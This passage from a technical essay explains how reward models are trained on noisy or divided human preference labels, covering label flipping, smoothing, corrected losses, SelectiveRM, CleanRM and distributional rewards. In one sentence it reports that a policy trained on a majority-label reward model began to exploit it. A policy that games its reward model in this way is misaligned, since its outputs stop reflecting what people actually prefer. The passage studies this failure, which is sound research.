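Whether to drop or flip suspect labels depends on how many of them are wrong. If a share w is wrong, flipping them all leaves a share 1 − w wrong, so flipping improves the labels only if w is more than half. If GPT-4's judgments are correct, w is about 84% for the pairs with the lowest preference strength, and flipping would help a lot. For pairs with a preference strength near zero, w is about 46%, and flipping would make the labels slightly worse. Dropping a pair cannot add an error, but it loses a comparison.

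In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained only on the weakest fifth of the pairs did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and flipping those labels improved them. The researchers then flipped the labels of the weakest 10%, trained a reward model on the whole dataset, and used it to train a policy. GPT-4 judged this policy more harmless than an ordinary one in 66% of comparisons and less harmless in 10%. For helpfulness, each policy won 20% of the comparisons and the rest were ties.

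The method needs a reliable way to identify wrong labels, and checking which pairs the reward model ranks against their label doesn't always work. In the dataset where the correct answer was longer in 95 of 100 pairs, a reward model that scores longer answers higher would rank the other five pairs against their labels. Flipping those five labels would make the longer answer the preferred one in every pair.

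### Softened labels

A developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong can treat every label as slightly uncertain. Let L be a pair's loss with its recorded label and L_rev the loss with the label reversed. The softened loss, also known as label smoothing, is

softened loss = (1 − α)L + αL_rev

where α is the chance of error that the developer allows for. For a single pair, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With α = 0.1, the softened loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.9, or a margin of 2.20, and rises beyond that, so the reward model has no reason to become almost certain of any label.

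Wang and colleagues found label softening useful even for pairs with very strong preferences. When they trained on only the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss soon approached zero but the loss on new pairs rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Softening the labels slowed this and improved accuracy on new pairs. They also combined softening with a term that pushes the model toward larger margins in clearer pairs. The policy trained with both won 69% of the harmlessness comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 7%, while the policy trained with the extra term alone won 22% and lost 6%, with ties in the rest. Softening probably accounts for most of the difference.

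Softening protects against overconfidence, but it does not undo flips. In the example with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, flips lower the observed probability to 0.74. Softening with α = 0.2 lowers the best-fitting probability further, to 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 = 0.64, and reduces the margin from 1.05 to 0.59.

### The corrected loss

Chowdhury and colleagues introduced a loss for preference pairs that does undo random flips, on average. They started from a model of random label noise that researchers had studied for ordinary classification in 2013. The corrected loss is

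corrected loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL_rev) / (1 − 2ε)

It has a minus sign where the softened loss has a plus sign. To see why it works, write T for the loss with the true label and F for the loss with the false one:

1. With probability 1 − ε the label survives, and the corrected loss is ((1 − ε)T − εF) / (1 − 2ε).
2. With probability ε the label flips, and the corrected loss is ((1 − ε)F − εT) / (1 − 2ε).
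3. In the average of the two, F appears once with the factor −ε(1 − ε) and once with +ε(1 − ε), so it cancels.
4. T is left with the factor ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

With a margin of 1 in favour of the better answer, T is 0.31 and F is 1.31. At ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 if the label is correct and 1.65 if it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which is the loss without any flips.

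The correction makes updates larger and less stable. It adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the weight of every pair, which is 0.33 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 2 at 0.4. At 0.5, where the labels are random, the formula divides by zero. The extra weight also applies to pairs the model already separates with confidence. For a single pair, the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so a network large enough to memorise each recorded label can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin on every pair, including those with wrong labels. The effects of wrong labels cancel only across many pairs that the model has to treat alike.

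Chowdhury and colleagues derived the loss for DPO and showed that the same argument covers separate reward models. To test it, they had GPT-2 Large write positive film reviews, and they flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. A sentiment classifier that served as the true reward gave these average scores to the reviews:

| Loss | DPO | Separate reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
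| Ordinary, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Softened | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrected | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The researchers had planted the flips, so they knew the rate. With real data, a developer has to estimate it or try several values and see which works best on held-out pairs. It is safer to guess too low. The corrected loss estimates the true probability as

(observed probability − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

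If the true flip rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, the correction raises the observed probability from 0.74 to 0.8, closer to the true 0.9. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, the correction raises the observed probability from 0.82 to 1.03. No probability can exceed 1, so training pushes the margin up without limit.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Margin in the example |
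|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.05 |
| Flip the wrong labels | Which labels are wrong | 2.20 if every guess is right |
| Soften with α = 0.2 | A rough error rate | 0.59 |
| Correct with ε = 0.2 | The flip rate, and that it is the same for every pair | 2.20 |

The last condition fails for the judge who favours long answers. A developer who measured the overall flip rate of 9.8% and used it in the corrected loss would turn the observed 0.26 into (0.26 − 0.098) / 0.804 = 0.20. The margin for good short answers would fall from −1.05 to −1.38, so the correction would strengthen the wrong preference.

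### Leaving out labels that disagree with their neighbours

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, avoids a single flip rate by comparing each label with what the reward model predicts for similar answers. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about matching two collections at the lowest total cost:

1. A fixed language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together.
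2. The reward model scores every answer in a batch.
3. For every labelled answer i and every scored answer j, the program adds the squared distance between the texts to the loss between label i and score j. The sum is the cost of matching them.
4. It finds the cheapest matching that covers only a share κ of the batch. The researchers set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the share of wrong labels.
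5. The reward model trains on the matched answers, and the process repeats.

If an answer is labeled "bad" but the reward model scores similar answers as good, every possible match is poor because no other answer is both similar to it and scored as bad. The program tends to leave such answers out.

The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and measured how well the reward models predicted the original labels of new answers. In the table, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

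| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Correction with overall flip rates | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM came first on all three, but its lead over the best alternative was small. Policies trained with its scores were also somewhat safer. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the share of safe responses on three tests of harmful requests rose from 72.7% to 74.5%, from 21.7% to 26.8% and from 65.8% to 68.4%.

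Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent with each other than wrong ones, and that it could fail if the noise looks systematic. A judge who always rejects short answers gives similar answers the same wrong label, so these labels are consistent with their neighbours and easy to match. A correct label for an unusual answer may be hard to match and get discarded. The method also needs a label for each answer on its own, so a developer with preference pairs would have to adapt it.

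### A small set of trusted labels

Developers cannot detect a pattern that runs through all the labels from those labels alone, so more recent methods add a few labels that the developer trusts. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a successor to SelectiveRM that estimates a separate error rate for each answer, because they argue that a single rate is unrealistic. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and the answer says 2 PM, nearly every annotator will notice, but their choice between an answer that offers practical help and one that offers sympathy is much less predictable.

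CleanRM assumes that 5% of the labels are known to be correct. For each of the other answers, a small network estimates two rates: the chance that a good answer was labeled bad and the chance that a bad answer was labeled good. CleanRM uses these estimates to correct for the labeling errors, compares the result with the trusted labels of similar answers, and adjusts the estimates until the two match as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with a version of the corrected loss that uses each answer's own rates.

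The researchers tested CleanRM with labels whose chance of being flipped depended on the answer. On HelpSteer, the measure from the previous table was −0.187 with ordinary training, which is worse than always predicting the average, 0.286 with SelectiveRM, and 0.343 with CleanRM. CleanRM's result fell to 0.100 when they replaced each answer's own flip rate with one overall rate, so nearly half of its gain over ordinary training came from knowing where errors were likely. Like SelectiveRM, CleanRM handles only labels for single answers.

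Frankel and colleagues' method, ABC-Align, does work with pairs. It has the AI judge label the pairs that people have already labelled, uses the differences to estimate the judge's bias, and corrects the training on all the other pairs. The best strength for the correction, on a scale from 0 to 1, is approximately

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where n is the number of human-labelled pairs and S measures the variation in the human gradients that the AI's gradients do not predict. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the strength is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.9 with 900. With few human labels, the estimate of the bias is itself so noisy that correcting for all of it would do more harm than good. In their experiments, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, this worked better than earlier ways of combining a few human labels with many AI labels.

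A developer who constructs rejected answers can often use trusted labels more simply, because they know the likely causes of error in advance. Someone could check a random sample of pairs and count the errors separately for each kind of edit, prompt or answer length. With the judge who favours long answers, a sample of 200 pairs would contain about 20 wrong labels. That overall rate looks tolerable, but counting by length would show that about 16 of the errors are in the 20 or so pairs where the better answer is much shorter.

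## When annotators disagree about which answer is worse

Counting the wrong labels in a sample works only if someone can tell which labels are wrong. Attentive annotators who understand the task still choose different answers, for reasons that call for different remedies:

- **Carelessness.** An annotator prefers "2 hours 45 minutes" to "2 hours 35 minutes" for the train question. The subtraction is wrong, so the label is a mistake.
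- **An ambiguous request.** A user asks "How far is York?", and one answer gives the distance while the other gives the travel time. Annotators divide because they read the question differently, and a clearer prompt would settle it.
- **Different wishes.** Both answers give 2 hours 35 minutes, but only one shows its working. Some people want the working and others only want the time, so neither label is wrong.

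Only the first case is label noise.

### Disagreement as information

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that whether disagreement is noise depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so an annotator who gives a different one has made a mistake. Labelling an ambiguous picture leaves some room for reasonable disagreement. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on people's beliefs and experience, so the spread of answers is part of what a developer needs to know.

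Stricter instructions can raise agreement without improving the labels. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The coders agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, which few viewers would do. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes a similar case for preference data, and adds that developers should choose annotators who reflect the people the model will serve.

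Not every dissenting vote is informative. One way to check is to ask the same person again. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched a dataset of chatbot ratings for people who had rated an identical answer more than once. One annotator gave the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. In 44 cases the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these, and in another 14 the person seemed to have formed one on the spot. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 points and then 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

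In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, excluding the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They may not be better judges, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent for that reason alone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

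Asking the same annotators again also cannot reveal that a criterion is ambiguous. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can give the same judgment every time and still disagree with the other.

### Ten causes of divided preferences

The most detailed study of why annotators divide is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

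| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 or 53 words on gold and silver necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
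| Ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A false statement that some annotators miss | 14% | 24% |

A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences, not their mistakes. The table supports this only in part, because it has no category for careless clicks. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher who looks for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one, even if the dissenting annotator wasn't paying attention. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6).

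They also tested reward models on pairs that divided annotators. One model, trained on the combined ratings in HelpSteer2, predicted a score from 1 to 5 for each answer. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A developer who saw only these scores would hardly notice the disagreement.

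Small margins between a reward model's scores for two answers did not identify the pairs that annotators disagreed on either. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority label lowered the models' confidence on all kinds of pairs but did not make them better at identifying the ones with disagreement.

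### Six votes against four

Suppose ten annotators compare the train answer that shows its working (A) with the bare one (B), and six prefer A. If the developer keeps all ten votes, the loss per vote is

loss = −0.6 log σ(margin) − 0.4 log σ(−margin)

If six of ten annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss over their votes is lowest when σ(margin) = 0.6, where the margin is A's reward minus B's. This corresponds to a margin of ln(6/4) = 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the four votes for B no longer count, and the loss keeps falling toward zero as the margin grows, just as it would if all ten people had preferred A. A reward model that reaches a margin of 4 has a loss of 0.02 on the majority label, but its average loss on the ten votes is 1.62, compared with 0.67 at a margin of 0.41.

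Using more annotators per pair can hide more of the disagreement if only the majority label is kept. Suppose that, across many similar pairs, 60% of people prefer the answer that shows its working. With one vote per pair, about 60% of the labels favour that answer, and the reward model can still learn the right margin. With a majority of nine votes, 73% of the labels favour it. With a majority of 101 votes, about 98% do, so the developer pays for about a hundred times as many votes as with single labels and loses almost all information about the disagreement.

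Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared vote shares with majority labels on real data. For 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), where most pairs have a clear answer. On a test of ordinary human preferences, vote shares gave higher accuracy (59.3% against 57.1%) and a lower average squared error in the predicted probabilities (0.236 against 0.295). Always predicting even odds would give an error of 0.25, so the majority-label model's confidence made its predictions worse on average. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the majority-label model soon began to exploit it.

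A majority label also hides whether the rejected answer was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. For example, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible answers to when the country became independent, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined other territories to form Malaysia in 1963. At least two answers had majority support for 79% of the 107 prompts, although a single-winner label would keep only one. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, though, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two such answers. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but not that those answers reflect distinct points of view.

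### A weak majority and a strong minority

Keeping every vote preserves how many people are on each side but not how much they care. Suppose the value of an answer to a person can be measured, and consider two groups of users:

| Group | 60% of people | 40% of people | Share of votes for A | Average advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefer A by 0.1 | Prefer B by 1 | 60% | −0.34 |
| 2 | Prefer A by 1 | Prefer B by 0.1 | 60% | +0.56 |

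If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the two groups produce identical data, and a reward model trained on either group's data learns a margin of 0.41 in favour of A, even though B is better on average in the first group. No change to the loss can fix this, because the labels don't distinguish the groups.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot can ask users whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants, which greatly harms the minority who need them.

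They prove two results. The first describes what a reward model learns from comparisons with hidden context. Define an answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, as the average probability that it beats the other answers. With unlimited data, comparisons between random pairs and a free choice of score for every answer,

score(A) > score(B) exactly when Borda count(A) > Borda count(B)

The second result is that no method can always rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons give the right order if differences between people affect every answer in the same random way, but the Pell Grant case doesn't meet that condition.

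The Borda count matters for the choice of rejected answers, because an answer's score depends on what a developer compares it with. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Between A and B alone, A wins 60% of votes and gets the higher score. If the developer adds C, which everyone considers worse than B, the averages change:

- A beats B with probability 0.6 and C with 0.6, for an average of 0.6.
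- B beats A with probability 0.4 and C with 1, for an average of 0.7.
- C beats A with probability 0.4 and B with 0, for an average of 0.2.

B now scores highest, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A rejected answer can therefore reverse the order of two good answers if it is plainly worse than only one of them.

People don't always vote for the answer they prefer, and they are less consistent when their preference is weak. Votes therefore carry some information about the strength of preferences, but not enough to determine which answer is better on average. If 60% of people prefer A by 2, 40% prefer B by 5, and each votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, A gets 53% of the votes even though B is better by 0.8 on average. A person who prefers B by 5 already chooses it 99% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change the votes.

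Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They let each person's values run from 0 to 1 and use β for how closely votes follow them. If each person makes only one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best achievable average value exceeds the method's result by a factor of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

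At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case people would get about 40% of the highest possible average value. The usual procedure of fitting one reward model and then applying reinforcement learning can do much worse than this.

### Dropping pairs, ties and strength ratings

The simplest response when annotators disagree about a pair is to leave it out. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, while also recording how strong each preference was. Three to five annotators compared each pair and rated one answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better", scored as 1, 2 or 3 with a positive or negative sign to show which answer they preferred. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings, averaged and rounded them, and dropped the pair if the three spanned more than two points (10% of tasks) or averaged about zero (22%).

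Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That says little about the quality of the labels, because removing dissenting ratings always makes the remaining ones agree more. It also removes exactly the strong minority in the example above. Suppose three annotators find A slightly better and two find B much better:

| Treatment | What the reward model trains on |
|---|---|
| Majority label | A is better |
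| Every vote | 60% prefer A |
| Drop every divided pair | Nothing |
| Three most similar ratings | A is slightly better, with no sign of dissent |
| Average of all ratings | B is better, by 0.6 |

Only averaging all the ratings reflects a minority's strong preference. But averaging treats "much better" as meaning the same to everyone, and it gives more influence to people who habitually use the ends of the scale. Dropping the pairs that annotators disagree on leaves the reward model with no training on such cases, though it still has to score them in use.

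A developer can instead label a pair as a tie when annotators are divided, which pushes the margin to zero. That is right for a five–five vote, but it treats a six–four vote the same way. The label is also the same whether annotators find the two answers equally good or strongly prefer opposite ones. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offered no tie option, so that annotators would look harder for differences. This had some effect, since 45.5% of pairs whose answers had received equal helpfulness ratings still showed a consistent preference.

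Multiplying each pair's loss by the rated strength of the preference, so that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", raised a 70-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. Requiring a larger reward margin for stronger preferences left the score at 91.5.

### Graded labels with learned thresholds

Both of those methods need a developer to decide how much more "much better" is worth. *Beyond Binary Preferences* introduced a method that learns this from the data. It divides the range of possible margins into zones, one for each grade and one around zero for ties, and adjusts the boundaries during training. If "slightly better" covers margins from 0.5 to 1.5, then

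P(slightly better) = σ(1.5 − margin) − σ(0.5 − margin)

At a margin of 1, this gives a 24% chance of "slightly better", 38% of a stronger preference for the same answer, 20% of a tie and 18% of a preference for the other answer. Training on a "slightly better" label therefore stops increasing the margin once the margin is large enough.

On RewardBench, the method made 282 wrong rankings, compared with 433 for the ordinary loss. The average margin of the wrong rankings fell from 3.83 to 0.50, although part of that fall probably comes from smaller margins on all pairs, including those ranked correctly.

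Random grades lowered the method's accuracy, as described above, but moving every label one grade up or down barely changed it (84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise). This suggests that the method can tolerate annotators who use the scale differently. It does not show that the method can handle divided votes, because a one-grade shift turns "slightly better" into "better" or a tie, never into a preference for the other answer. The experiments also used one combined grade per pair, which no longer showed how annotators had disagreed.

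### Predicting a spread of scores

A more ambitious alternative is for the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, every answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s is meant to show that people disagree about the answer. Another version predicts a probability for each of several score levels.

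They tested both on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model could not see which criterion applied, so the criterion was hidden context. The test was how often a model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one:

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
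| Score levels, ranked by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, ranked by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, not from predicting the range alone. This ranking penalises an answer that does very badly on one criterion. If the range reflected differences between people rather than criteria, the same rule would give a small group something close to a veto. A policy still has to give one answer, so someone has to choose a rule for turning ranges into a ranking.

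The formula also has a technical problem, which is that pairs alone cannot determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give A a 76% chance, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

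Their remedy is to add two labels to single answers, one for whether the answer passes a low standard of quality and one for whether it passes a high standard. Suppose the standards are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people think an answer passes the low standard and 16% think it passes the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so people disagree more.

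With these labels, the MultiPref model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 71.7% to as much as 82.1%. But the labels came from a strong existing reward model or a language-model judge, so much of the gain may be knowledge passed on from that model. One model's judgment is also a poor substitute for the share of annotators who preferred each answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained their version on all the votes, including ties and strength of preference. It was about as accurate as ordinary reward models and better at finding divided pairs, but its score on that task was only 0.58 to 0.65, where chance is 0.5. A single mean and spread may also describe the ratings poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' ratings often form separate clusters, so it predicts distributions that can have several peaks. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses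 a set of reward functions. If 60% of annotators prefer A, 60% of the functions should score A higher. Each function can then train its own policy, which multiplies the training compute.

Some methods that predict distributions still leave out opposite votes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats labels that contradict the recorded preference as errors and filters them out. It counts disagreement as real only when annotators agree on which answer is better but differ about how good the other one is.

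### Constructed answers have no voters

When a developer labels an answer as rejected because it was constructed to be worse, the label looks the same as one on which every annotator agreed. That is appropriate if a program has changed a correct answer of 35 minutes to 45, since nobody who checks the subtraction would prefer the wrong answer. But developers also construct rejected answers that are too long, too blunt or too ready to refuse, and length, bluntness and when to refuse are among the things people disagree about most.

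Suppose a developer wants concise answers and has a model pad each one to make the rejected version. If six in ten people prefer the short necklace answer, the correct reward margin is 0.41. Training on the constructed label keeps pushing the margin past that, as it did for the durations converted to minutes, and the dataset contains no dissenting votes that could reveal the problem. The designer's judgment replaces the annotators' votes, as it did when Olmo 3's developers limited differences in length partly because they preferred the shorter answers themselves.

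A developer may want its model to refuse whenever a request could be dangerous, even if most users would rather have the answer. The label then records the developer's policy, and annotators' votes against it are not errors to correct.

Checking labels with a language model will not reveal where people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a language-model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A constructed pair that rejects an unnecessary refusal would therefore usually pass the check, whether or not people agree with the label.

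A small panel can do better, as the clinicians did for PRMB. If ten people judge a sample of the padded pairs and split six to four, the developer can train every pair of that kind towards a probability of 0.6 instead of 1. This takes far fewer votes than labelling every pair, but it assumes that people would split the same way on every padded pair, and ten votes give only a rough estimate of that split.

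Constructing answers can also reveal disagreement that sampling misses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 language models. For example, some people would offer religious comfort to a user struggling with a loss, and others would offer secular advice. If the model writes only secular replies, annotators can't show that they prefer religious ones. Only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included one with traditional values. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked a single model for four answers that represented diverse values.

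People then chose among answers written this way, producing 233,319 comparisons. At least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. The designer still decides which differences to ask for but leaves the choice of rejected answer to the annotators.
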